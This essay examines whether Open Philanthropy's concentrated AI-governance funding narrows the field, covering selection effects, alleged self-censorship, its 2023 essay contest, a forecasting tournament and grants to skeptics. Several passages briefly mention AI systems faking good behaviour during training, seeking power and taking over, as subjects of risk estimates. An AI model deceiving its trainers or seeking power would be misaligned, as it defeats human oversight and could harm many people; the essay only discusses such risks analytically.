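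Coefficient Giving also says it helps its most promising grantees by making multi-year grants, putting them in touch with communications specialists and sometimes offering more money than they requested. Most grantees would welcome this help, but a funder that helps with communications is at least close to being involved in the grantee's public statements, which a strictly hands-off funder would leave alone.

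### Staff opinions and grantee opinions

In November 2024, lukeprog wrote that Open Philanthropy's AI teams spent almost no time advocating specific policies. They paid many people and organizations to develop and debate ideas, and these grantees often backed different policies, sometimes nearly opposite ones. He also wrote that most of the AI money had gone to training people and to basic research rather than to campaigns for particular measures.

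If this is right, the funder pays for both sides of some policy arguments, which is good evidence that it does not dictate grantees' conclusions. But people can disagree about policy while agreeing about what matters. One grantee may want governments to license the most advanced AI systems and another may think licensing would be a disaster, yet both are writing about those systems rather than about software that screens job applicants. Disagreement among grantees is therefore only weak evidence that the funder does not influence which questions they study.

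A member of the funder's AI governance team wrote that people, including some who were not grantees, often asked for the team's thoughts on their plans, and that the team would tell them if it considered a plan counterproductive. Answering honestly is reasonable and useful. But a program officer's objection matters more to a grantee than a colleague's because the officer will write up the next grant, so the grantee may treat it as a condition even if the officer meant it as advice.

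Grantees do criticize the leading AI companies in public. lukeprog thought that several grantee organizations did this regularly in their official communications, and that it should happen more. When some readers doubted how common it was, he posted a list of 32 links that a colleague had collected. After a reader questioned some of the names, he withdrew two journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. Of the remaining 30 links, 27 lead to posts by individuals on X, some of them Open Philanthropy's own staff, and six of those are by one researcher, Adam Gleave. lukeprog called the list a convenience sample. It shows that people with Open Philanthropy's money can criticize AI companies in public, but it gives little support to his claim about official communications.

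The funder is also not an AI company, though it has closer ties than usual to one. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and is married to one of its founders. lukeprog acknowledged that some organizations may prefer donors without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies.

### How a field can tilt without pressure

Suppose five honest research groups study question A and five study question B. A funder interested in A funds only the groups that study it. They use the money to train people who start new groups on A, so the number of A groups doubles each round and reaches 40 after three rounds. B still has five groups, so A's share of the field has grown from half to 89 percent. Nobody told any group what to study or conclude, and all 45 could truthfully say that the funder had never interfered with their work.

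*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a similar case in medicine, a disagreement that began in the late 1970s over drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. A group around Bernard Lown at Harvard thought the drugs might be dangerous, limited them to high-risk patients and judged them by whether patients survived, which takes years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more hopeful and judged the drugs by whether the irregular beats stopped, which takes days or weeks.

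Drug companies funded the researchers who were hopeful about the drugs, and those researchers published a great deal and rose in the profession. Morganroth chaired a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs, and his kind of measure slowly became standard even among researchers without industry money. When Winkle later identified potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. By then they had killed an estimated tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Yet Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he worked with industry, which had picked him because of his views.

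Holman and Bruner wanted to rule out the possibility that money had unconsciously changed people's minds, so they simulated 20 researchers whose beliefs funding could not affect. They adapted a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which researchers choose between treatment A, which works 50 percent of the time, and treatment B, which works 45 percent of the time. Each round, every researcher tries the treatment she thinks is better, then uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs from her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.

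Holman and Bruner made three changes. Some researchers now run more trials than others. Their methods also differ, so that some of them honestly measure B as the better treatment. And researchers occasionally leave, and each newcomer copies the method of someone already there. The chance that she copies researcher *k* is

*E*ₖ / Σ*E*

where *E*ₖ is the number of trials that *k* runs each round and Σ*E* is the total for everyone she might copy. Industry, which sells B, then pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method makes B look good enough. In one set of simulations B had to succeed more than 48 percent of the time by the researcher's own measure.

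Suppose a newcomer has 19 colleagues who each run 75 trials, and five of them use methods that favor B. The chance that she learns her method from one of the five equals their share of the trials, which is 5/19, or 26 percent. If industry pays each of the five to run another 100 trials, they now run 875 of the community's 1,925 trials, and the chance rises to 45 percent. Holman and Bruner found that the more money industry spent, the less likely the community was to settle on the better treatment. The effect disappeared when everyone used the same method, because industry then had no differences in method to select from.

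Unlike a drug company, which profits from one particular answer, Open Philanthropy had no product to sell and, according to lukeprog, was very unsure how large the risks from AI were and which were worst. But a sincere belief that transformative AI is the most important problem can filter applicants as effectively as a profit motive. Mistakes are also harder to find in AI governance, because nobody can run a trial of how to govern a technology that doesn't exist yet. Heart researchers could eventually count deaths, and many who had industry funding helped lead the trial that exposed the drugs' dangers.

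Adding another funder as a remedy can make things worse in the model. Suppose a public agency supports anyone who runs at least 75 trials a round. A researcher who runs 60 trials on her own and another 20 with industry money qualifies, while a colleague who also runs 60 on her own but has no industry money doesn't. By funding on merit, the agency has reinforced industry's choice. Holman and Bruner found that the agency improved the community's accuracy if it ignored the trials that industry had paid for.

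New donors to AI governance could easily make the agency's mistake. If they look for strong track records, as Coefficient Giving does, they will favor centers that built their records with Good Ventures' money. That does no harm if Good Ventures chose well, but it won't correct a bad choice. To correct one, a donor would need to consider what applicants had done with the money they had, and look for people who never had much. Many donors also take advice from the same source. According to lukeprog, Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks, although they turned down most of its recommendations.

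Grantees can adopt rules to protect themselves, such as the guidelines Holman and Bruner discuss for scientists who take industry money. These recommend freedom to publish, several sources of funding, protection for whistle-blowers, regular contact with a wide range of interested people, and independent oversight. Holman and Bruner do not object to these rules but argue that even perfect compliance would not prevent selection. In the heart-drug case, there was no misconduct to report, dissenters regularly attended the conferences, and a regulator oversaw the process.

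The same limit applies to independence policies at institutes such as RAND. If an institute doesn't let donors alter or block its reports, and enforces this, it has a good answer to anyone who suspects that a donor wrote its conclusions. Politico's reporting on AI fellows in Washington encouraged suspicions of that kind. But such a policy doesn't stop donors from influencing which subjects the institute studies. An institute might employ ten people on catastrophic risks from AI and two on automated hiring because a donor offered to pay for the ten.

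Some organizations have gone further and refused the money. Oliver Habryka recalled that the Alignment Research Center, a technical safety group, avoided Open Philanthropy's funding for a time because of conflicts of interest. This protects the group that refuses, but Habryka thought such groups had absorbed a very large share of the money available from other donors, which left everyone else more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

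### Learning what not to say

A funder's choice of grantees would skew a field even if every grantee said exactly what she thought. Some critics believe that grantees also censor themselves because they anticipate what the funder will dislike.

A grantee can be deterred from publishing without any action by the funder. Suppose a center hopes for a $3 million renewal from its only donor, and its director believes that publishing a certain article would lower the chance of getting it by five percentage points. The article then has an expected cost of $150,000. If the donor paid for only a fifth of the budget, or $600,000, the expected cost would be $30,000. The director acts on her guess about the donor's reaction, whether or not it is right. A hands-off funder that says little about its dislikes may make this worse, because its grantees have to guess.

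Habryka made the best-known version of the charge in 2024. He warned that he was speculating about behavior that people have reasons to disguise, though he was quite confident of the broad trends. He thought Open Philanthropy had come to prefer grantees who posed no risk to its reputation and who had what it considered good judgment about public communication. It would never state these conditions, he said, but people who failed to infer and meet them would get less and less money. He thought grantees could by then criticize OpenAI safely, but that criticizing Anthropic was slightly risky, especially if they called the company harmful without adding some praise.

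As evidence, he listed well-known figures in AI safety who, he believed, could no longer get Open Philanthropy funding for the work they thought most important. He conceded that it had funded almost all of them, directly or indirectly, in 2022, but said the situation had changed since then. Another commenter pointed out that many early AI safety researchers now worked for AI companies or governments and didn't need grants. The list is weak evidence of punishment because some of the people on it might never have applied, and a funder can turn down a project for many reasons.

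Habryka made a more specific allegation about FAR AI, a technical safety organization. His impression was that it had been unhappy with pressure from Open Philanthropy to do less of the research it considered important and more recruitment and training. The claim is secondhand and isn't about governance, but it is relevant because Gleave, who runs FAR AI, wrote six of the critical posts on lukeprog's list. If Habryka is right, FAR AI was free to criticize AI companies but less free to choose its own work. Evidence that grantees can speak freely doesn't show that they are free in other ways.

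Another commenter in the same discussion, who was less bothered than Habryka by political caution, said Open Philanthropy had an "intellectual monoculture". According to the commenter, people near the funder were supposed to check with others before they spoke or acted, and they criticized action much more readily than inaction. The commenter also claimed to have seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several attempts to explain the dangers of AI plainly to policymakers.

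Such blocking would be active intervention in what people say, and much harder to defend than a preference for certain applicants. The commenter named no cases. Open Philanthropy would probably have answered that the people involved were too inexperienced and could do damage, and the commenter agreed that few people knew both AI and policy well. The commenter also thought that the blocking had become less severe and that some of it might have prevented harm.

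### What the defenders reply

One of the commenter's examples was a short public statement in 2023 that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The commenter doubted that it would have appeared if its organizer, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, had been deeply embedded in Open Philanthropy's circle. But a member of Open Philanthropy's governance team wrote that staff had been excited about the statement and had spent time finding more people to sign it. Both accounts could be true, since people can support a bold statement they would never have started themselves. Still, the staff's help is hard to reconcile with a general policy of keeping people quiet.

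In December 2024 lukeprog addressed the suspicion that people in his position soften their views to remain respectable. He wrote that since 2010 his own reading of the arguments had been that if anyone builds superintelligence under conditions close to the present ones, everyone probably dies or loses nearly all power. He was less certain after accounting for other people's opinions. He wanted those who held a stronger view to argue for it "loudly and repeatedly", but added that most concrete progress had come from people who worked for years behind the scenes. Habryka guessed, though he said he was far from confident, that this quiet work had done more harm than good, partly because the people involved often couldn't talk about their real motives.

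If Habryka was right about that, those people were hiding their motives from officials and the public, but not from the funder, who already knew them. This pressure would exist with any donor. Another participant in the thread thought believers tone down their fears among outsiders, just as skeptics tone down their doubts among effective altruists. Linch, a third participant, thought people at both ends of any range of opinion tend to feel unfairly treated. If most people want a minimum wage of $15, those who want $0 and those who want $40 will both feel pressure to moderate. So a researcher may be right that she can't speak freely, even if the reason has little to do with who pays her.

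The argument resumed in 2026, when Rob Bensinger, a longtime associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted an accusation on X. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a cluster of people around Open Philanthropy wanted everyone worried about AI to play down their concerns to avoid looking alarmist. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that Karnofsky had publicly put the chance of disaster at 50 percent and had said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development. Alexander granted that Open Philanthropy worded its public statements carefully.

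Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a technical safety group that Open Philanthropy had funded. He wrote that Open Philanthropy's AI staff had never pressured him to play down his concerns, and that Bensinger had badly misdescribed their beliefs. Bensinger apologized for sounding harsher than he meant to and accepted that a great many past and present staff had very reasonable views, but he kept much of his broader criticism of effective altruist culture. Habryka thought Shlegeris was defending the wrong people. None of the staff Shlegeris had in mind still worked at Coefficient Giving, and Habryka was more concerned about those with authority there. He had come to believe that people one level below the leaders held more sensible views, but that these views had surprisingly little effect on the organization's priorities.

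Most of this dispute was about what the funder's staff believed, which is only indirectly relevant to what its grantees dare to say. A frank program officer may reassure applicants, or may show them which opinions the funder favors. Shlegeris's testimony is the most useful because he spoke about pressure on himself. But he and the staff he described were all very worried about AI, so he had little reason to feel pressure from them to sound less worried. A grantee who privately thinks the danger is exaggerated, or who wants to criticize Moskovitz, would provide a better test.

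### Evidence that could separate the two sides

In these exchanges people argued mostly from personal experience, private conversations and collected posts. Three other kinds of evidence would be more informative.

One way to check whether a funder penalizes criticism is to compare renewal rates. Suppose 28 of 40 grantees who publicly criticized the funder or its donors had their grants renewed (70 percent), compared with 34 of 40 similar grantees who had kept quiet (85 percent). With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Outsiders would also struggle to make the comparison, because Coefficient Giving's public databases list the grants it makes but not who applied and failed, or why. lukeprog wrote that most of the guesses he had heard about why his organization turned something down were wrong. Even equal renewal rates wouldn't show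 how many people kept quiet out of fear.

An anonymous survey could find those people. It would need to include former grantees and rejected applicants, and be run by someone who takes no money from Good Ventures. It should ask about specific acts, such as whether respondents had dropped or softened a publication in the past two years because they expected someone to object, and who that was. More donors would do little to fix the problem if most respondents named colleagues or government officials, but the freedom defense would be much weaker if most named the funder.

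Researchers could run the remaining test without the funder's cooperation. Holman and Bruner could tell that industry had selected Morganroth and not corrupted him because he had published on the same subject before and after working with industry. Many people in AI governance also published before their first grant, so a researcher could compare the earlier and later work of the scholars behind the 37 grants on Muehlhauser's list. If their views and topics already resembled the funder's and stayed much the same, the funder probably selected them for those views and topics. If their work moved toward the funder's views and topics after the money arrived, the change would suggest pressure or persuasion, and a survey would help to tell which.

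## Grants and prizes that went to skeptics and critics

One defense of Open Philanthropy is that, even if it mostly funded people who shared its outlook, it also often paid people who didn't, through prizes, research grants and salaries at institutions it supported. How far this answers the charge that concentrated funding narrows the range of views in the field depends on what the recipients thought Open Philanthropy had got wrong.

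### Four things to disagree about

Some critics think an AI disaster is less likely than the funder believes, or further off, or would happen in a different way. Others may share the funder's fear of advanced AI but disagree about policy, such as whether governments should license it. Some object to the funder itself, for example to its share of the field's money or its ties to AI companies. Others think the funder is asking the wrong question. They would start with how software already affects tenants, job applicants and suspects, or with the power of a few companies, and consider catastrophe later or not at all.

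A funder spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a danger would presumably like to find out if the danger doesn't exist, so it has good reason to pay for dissent about how likely the danger is. Work that rejects that question in favor of another subject is much less useful to the funder, because it takes money away from the funder's own subject. Even an open-minded funder would therefore probably pay for plenty of argument about likelihood and little work that rejects the question. Critics can accept that Open Philanthropy treated skeptics generously and still be right that the field studies too few questions.

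Dissent about policy is the easiest to find. As lukeprog reported, grantees often advocated different policies and sometimes nearly opposite ones.

### A contest to change the funder's mind

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy (2023) launched its AI Worldviews Contest to find considerations that could change its views on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The FTX Future Fund had started a similar but much larger contest before the fund collapsed, and Open Philanthropy hoped people who had begun essays for that contest would now publish them.

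Entrants had to estimate either the probability that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by January 1, 2043, or the probability that, if someone develops it by 2070, humanity loses control of it and suffers an existential catastrophe. The organizers defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at about what a human costs or less.

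The judges were Open Philanthropy employees, including some from its global health side. The organizers kept their names secret so that nobody would tailor an essay to one judge's beliefs, but published the range of the judges' estimates. These were about 10 to 45 percent for AGI by 2043 and about 5 to 50 percent for catastrophe given AGI by 2070. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on how much it changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third on how well it clarified the concepts.

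Open Philanthropy received 135 entries to its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest and awarded six winners a total of $225,000, in two prizes of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000 (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

One of the top prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for an argument from interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or dead in twenty years. If investors expected advanced AI soon, they would save less and borrow more, and long-term interest rates would rise. Rates had not risen, so either investors were wrong or such AI was not close. The other top prize went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution provides no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that leaves its makers unable to control its goals.

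David Wheaton estimated a less than 1 percent chance that AI systems would by default fake good behavior during training. Zach Freitas-Groff used classes of comparable events to estimate the risk of an AI takeover. Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. Alex Bates argued that earlier forecasts had handled uncertainty badly and made the risk look too high. All six essays leaned toward less danger or a later arrival of advanced AI than most of the judges expected, and five were mainly about danger.

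Several readers thought the winners were weak. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay and said he still stood by it almost word for word. Another reader pointed out that investors who are hopeful about AI might save more to profit from it, which would push rates down. Bates had combined survey answers by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives low answers more weight than a simple average does. If three people put a risk at 1, 10 and 50 percent, the simple average is about 20 percent, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 9 percent. One reader thought Bates should have used the simple average, which was 9.7 percent for his data. Another defended the geometric mean and thought Bates's real mistake was to treat the steps toward disaster as independent.

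Schukraft warned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. When a reader asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, he replied in a comment on the forum version of its announcement that the staff had no single view. He said he would not interpret the entries as collectively moving the judges' views "a ton". The judges had been looking for the best challenges to their worldview, he added, so it was no surprise that the winners were more skeptical than the judges.

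The reply is not damaging in itself, since a good funder wouldn't give up its beliefs whenever it ran an essay contest. But outsiders can't tell how much the judges changed their minds. Given the scoring, at least one judge presumably changed a belief, yet the announcement didn't include before-and-after estimates or identify the arguments that had persuaded anyone. Mowshowitz expected the effort to go to waste for this reason.

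The choice of judges also limits the contest's value as evidence of openness. The Future Fund had planned for a panel of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, to check its own judges' decisions. For the biggest prizes, it would pay $200,000 or more to an entrant whom the superforecasters favored and its judges had passed over. Schukraft explained that Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges but wanted essays that would update its own thinking, which an outsider could less easily represent. That makes sense if the aim is advice, but it meant that the people whose beliefs were being challenged chose the winners.

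Both questions presupposed that the arrival of AGI and the loss of control over it were the right topics. An entrant could win by arguing that the danger was tiny, but an essay arguing that a foundation should worry instead about software used in hiring would have answered neither question.

### The forecasting tournament

In the same announcement, Schukraft awarded a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. He called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI.

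The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so for distant questions the organizers rewarded participants for correctly predicting the other experts' and superforecasters' answers.

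The Forecasting Research Institute reported these median forecasts for AI. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
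| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups also disagreed about the total risk from all causes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and of extinction at 6 percent, compared with 9 percent and 1 percent for the median superforecaster. The groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading each other.

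A survey after the tournament, in which participants were to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, came closer to the contest's second question. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction at 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200, and the median AI expert put it at 6 and 7 percent. The most skeptical contest judge had put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 5 percent. Existential catastrophe covers more than extinction, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the typical superforecaster was probably more skeptical than anyone on the panel.

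The AI experts had ties to the funder's community. About 42 percent of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and one reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. These ties and the dropout rate make the superforecasters' low estimates a more serious challenge to Open Philanthropy.

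The superforecasters, the most impressive skeptics Open Philanthropy rewarded, thought extinction was less likely than it did but largely agreed with its choice of subject. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. People who put the risk of extinction at less than half a percent can still support more work on it if they think the world is spending too little.

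Later results have not settled who was right. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions with what happened. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. On four measures of progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent from the experts. The superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that year. But across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about extinction.

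Open Philanthropy funded the institute, not the tournament specifically. In October 2021, it supported planning work by Philip Tetlock, the institute's chief scientist. In December 2022, before the institute published the tournament's results, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $6,305,675 over three years (*Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*). It recommended another $10,080,000 over three years in February 2025 (*Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*, 2025).

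This is the best single piece of evidence for the paid-dissent defense. The institute published results that made the funder's main worry look exaggerated, and its next three-year grants were 60 percent larger. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel* lists another $1,071,000 to the institute for a panel of experts on AI progress. Open Philanthropy also lists $150,000 for a project to bring together forecasters who disagree about AI. The grants total about $17.6 million.

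Still, the institute measures what people believe and how well they predict, and is not a skeptical organization. The same methods could have produced frightening numbers. Most of the money went to work on forecasting in general. The funder showed some courage in paying for research that might embarrass it, but it was not paying people to argue that it is wrong.

### Two early grants

The grant to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is a clearer case of a funder backing someone it disagreed with. In April 2016 Open Philanthropy (2016) interviewed him about why he doubted "hard takeoff", the idea that an AI could improve so fast that no one else could keep up. Two months later it recommended a three-year grant for him to study a different scenario, in which people reach advanced AI by gradually accumulating ordinary software tools and no single company or country controls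 it.

Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016) explains the decision to fund Hanson. Staff did not think his scenario was necessarily the most likely one, and they disagreed with parts of his book on a society of emulated human brains. Their main worry was that they might later decide the scenario had been foreseeably very unlikely. But they thought he was a particularly original thinker, and they wanted more people to work through more possible futures. He had outlined the project before they offered support. They were fairly confident that nobody else would fund it, and he planned to study something else without the grant.

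Hanson's grant came to $277,435, including $12,910 that Open Philanthropy added in 2017 when the university raised its charge for releasing him from teaching. Good Ventures' *George Mason University — Research into Future AI Scenarios* (2016) also lists the grant, so readers can trace the money to that foundation. Open Philanthropy paid for research that nobody else would have funded, on a scenario it doubted. But Hanson shared its interest in AI that transforms the world, and staff counted this in his favor.

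The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, looks like a more surprising grantee. In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky and Helen Toner talked to two of the foundation's technologists about how Open Philanthropy could support work on long-term AI policy, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016). The foundation received $199,000 that November. Good Ventures' *Electronic Frontier Foundation — AI Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016) gives the purpose as preliminary work, led by Eckersley, on policy questions related to progress in AI.

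Neither record describes the grant as support for a critic. The group's concerns, such as privacy and free expression online, overlap with those of people who think Open Philanthropy asks the wrong question, and Eckersley may have brought some of those concerns with him. But Open Philanthropy chose the subject, approached the group about it, and paid for the work.

### Dissenters at funded institutions

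Some critics received the funder's money less directly, or at least worked close to the funder. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, drafted *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which breaks the danger into steps and multiplies their probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of his figures for 2070, he gave a 65 percent chance that it becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and act, and an 80 percent chance that people have strong incentives to do so. He gave a 40 percent chance that safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones, and a 65 percent chance that some systems then seek power and do enormous damage. The product is about 14 percent, and his remaining steps lowered the chance of existential catastrophe to about 5 percent.

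Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the draft, and Carlsmith published their reviews. Some thought his estimate was far too low and others far too high, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who put the chance at a tiny fraction of 1 percent. The step-by-step format makes it easy to see where reviewers disagree. A reviewer who accepts Carlsmith's other probabilities but gives the third step 4 percent instead of 40 gets an overall estimate of 0.5 percent.

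Thorstad was then at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, a research group in philosophy and economics that counted Open Philanthropy among its donors. His paper *High Risk, Low Reward* attacks a reason for caring so much about extinction in the first place. Suppose each century humanity survives is worth *v*, and the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is then

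*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, the value of the future rises by exactly *fv*, where *v* is the value of one century. A project that removes a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of one century, whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent. On these assumptions, reducing the danger is no more valuable in a more dangerous world, because another century of equal danger follows, though people who think the world is very dangerous often assume otherwise. They can avoid this conclusion if they expect the risk to fall sharply once humanity gets through the next century or so, but Thorstad doubts that they have good grounds to expect this.

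If Thorstad is right, part of Open Philanthropy's reason for focusing on transformative AI is weaker than it looked. The funder explained in 2020 that this focus was part of its longtermist work, meaning work based on the importance of the very long-run future. Thorstad is therefore a funded critic of that focus, though the funding reached him as a salary at an institute, and his argument alone does not create funding for research on other questions.

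Epoch AI, which studies trends in machine learning and forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, received $1,960,000 in general support in 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — General Support (2022)*. One of its researchers was Matthew Barnett, the skeptic who felt that people in effective altruism had mostly ignored his arguments. In the same 2024 discussion, he said he would accept a non-negligible increase in the risk from AI in exchange for faster progress, and he did not think AI governance should aim to keep humans in control. He also thought people overrated the danger that an AI would pretend to share human values until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Another participant, Linch, observed that Barnett's estimate of the overall risk was still fairly close to the median in those circles. Barnett's dissent was mostly about values and the aims of policy, so a survey of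 probabilities alone would not have shown it.

In 2025 Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch and founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary jobs, with money from private investors. The funder had paid for an institution that employed people whose aims were nearly opposite to the funder's, as one would expect if it left grantees alone. But it paid them to measure and forecast AI, not to argue for speeding it up. The episode also gives a funder some reason to ask applicants about their values, which would narrow the range of people it supports.

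Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp are a much more awkward example for the defense. Their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk* criticized the study of existential risk for relying on contestable moral and technological assumptions, and called for more diverse approaches and more democratic decisions. Cremer was at the Future of Humanity Institute, which had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, and Kemp was at Cambridge. In an online account of writing the paper, they reported losing friends and collaborators over it and said that some colleagues had tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending funders.

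Cremer and Kemp did not claim that a funder had threatened anyone, and they said they did not know whether the fears were justified. Their case shows that people paid partly by Open Philanthropy could publish a fundamental critique. But no known grant paid for writing it, and its publication despite those fears is not enough to support the defense.

| Case | What the dissent was about | What Open Philanthropy paid for |
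|---|---|---|
| Contest winners | Likelihood | $225,000 in prizes |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Likelihood, through its forecasters | A $75,000 prize and about $17.6 million in grants, but not the tournament |
| Robin Hanson | Likelihood, mainly how AI would arrive | $277,435 for research |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | No stated disagreement | $199,000 for research |
| Carlsmith's skeptical reviewers | Likelihood | Carlsmith's report, for which it sought reviews |
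| David Thorstad | Likelihood and the question | Support for his institute |
| Matthew Barnett | Policy and its aims | Support for Epoch, not Mechanize |
| Cremer and Kemp | The question, and the influence of funders | Support for Cremer's institute, but no known grant for the paper |

Almost none of these cases involve criticism of the funder itself. More recently, Dustin Moskovitz, the donor, joined the backers of Oliver Habryka's new funding round, which is the best example of his supporting a critic of the funder. But Habryka is well known and runs an important forum, so a junior researcher might not be able to count on the same tolerance.

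### "Hundreds of people"

The six winning contest entries had eight authors. Adding Hanson, Thorstad and the founders of Mechanize brings the named cases to 13 people, far fewer than the hundreds who, according to lukeprog, took Open Philanthropy's money and rejected fundamental premises of its work on global catastrophic risks. He linked to one example.

The claim could still easily be true. Open Philanthropy has paid for fellowships, university labs and whole institutes, and few employers ask staff for their views on existential risk. If its grants had reached 2,000 people and one in ten dismissed the danger from AI, it would have funded 200 skeptics.

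But a count of people does not measure how much dissent the funder paid for. The funder's work on global catastrophic risks includes pandemics, so the count would seem to include a virologist who studies vaccines with its money and thinks AI risk is science fiction, although nobody has paid her to write about AI. It would also include a machine learning student who takes a scholarship and privately dismisses the funder's worries. Such people show that the funder does not impose a test of belief, which is a point in its favor, but they add to the range of views in AI governance only if they publish what they think.

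An inexpensive anonymous survey could check the claim by asking 200 randomly chosen grantees how likely they think a catastrophe from AI is and whether they have published that view. This would estimate the share of grantees giving each answer to within about seven percentage points. Comparing their answers to the two questions would be useful to both the funder's critics and its defenders.

lukeprog withdrew two journalists from his sample of people criticizing AI companies because they wrote for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, and Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect. Habryka had asked about only one of them, but lukeprog's colleague checked again and found that both were mistakes. lukeprog instead offered a similar post by Matt Reardon, a grantee. Habryka had also questioned the inclusion of Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, but Neyman stayed in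 the sample because Open Philanthropy had funded the center before.

The correction was minor, and the rest of the sample still shows people the funder supported attacking powerful companies. But this is poor evidence that they disagree with the funder. In his first post, lukeprog had called the leading AI companies' safety precautions inadequate and said that people criticized those companies too rarely, so a grantee who accuses one of them of recklessness is agreeing with him.

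### How much, how often and by whose invitation

The two sets of prizes in 2023 came to $300,000. That would be at least 1 percent of Open Philanthropy's AI grants that year only if those grants totaled $30 million or less. It is 0.07 percent of the $409 million that Manifund attributed to Coefficient Giving for 2025. The contest money averages about $1,670 for each of the 135 entries. Prizes of this size can reward an essay that someone wanted to write anyway, but nobody can plan a career as a skeptic around them.

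A small share of the money may be enough for skeptics, because one good essay can change how a foundation spends $100 million, and arguments about likelihood cost less to produce than laboratory research or a training program. A stronger criticism is that a prize provides no continuing support. A skeptic with three years of salary can answer objections, collect data and train students, and so build a rival school of thought. Hanson got three years of funding, but he and the Electronic Frontier Foundation each appear only once on the 2020 list of governance grants. They may not have asked for more, but the Future of Humanity Institute and 80,000 Hours, which shared more of the funder's outlook, both appear there with renewals.

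The Forecasting Research Institute is the main exception, and it matters because the funder renewed its grant after the unwelcome results. The renewal is evidence against the view that the funder punishes bad news. But perhaps the funder likes forecasting and finds disagreement easiest to respect when it comes as a number from a careful tournament.

It also matters whether criticism is invited or volunteered. A funder that invites criticism chooses the question, the deadline and usually the judges, and it is ready to hear the answer. Carlsmith's reviewers, the contest winners and the forecasters who disagreed about AI were all invited in this way. Cremer and Kemp volunteered their criticism, and their colleagues worried about the consequences. Hanson's case falls in between, because he had his own plan before the funder offered to pay for it. Volunteered criticism is more likely to raise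 something the funder has not thought of, so a few more grants like Hanson's would strengthen the defense of concentrated funding more than another contest would.

### Present harms and corporate power

The charge that concentrated funding narrows the field is hardest to answer for work that rejects the funder's question. The Electronic Frontier Foundation is the only digital-rights group on the list of 37 governance grants up to 2020, and its $199,000 grant was for work on questions about progress in AI. Open Philanthropy funded work on immediate problems only if that work might also help with transformative AI, and its 2024 call for proposals set a similar limit. No known grant for research on present harms for its own sake was close in size to the Forecasting Research Institute's funding.

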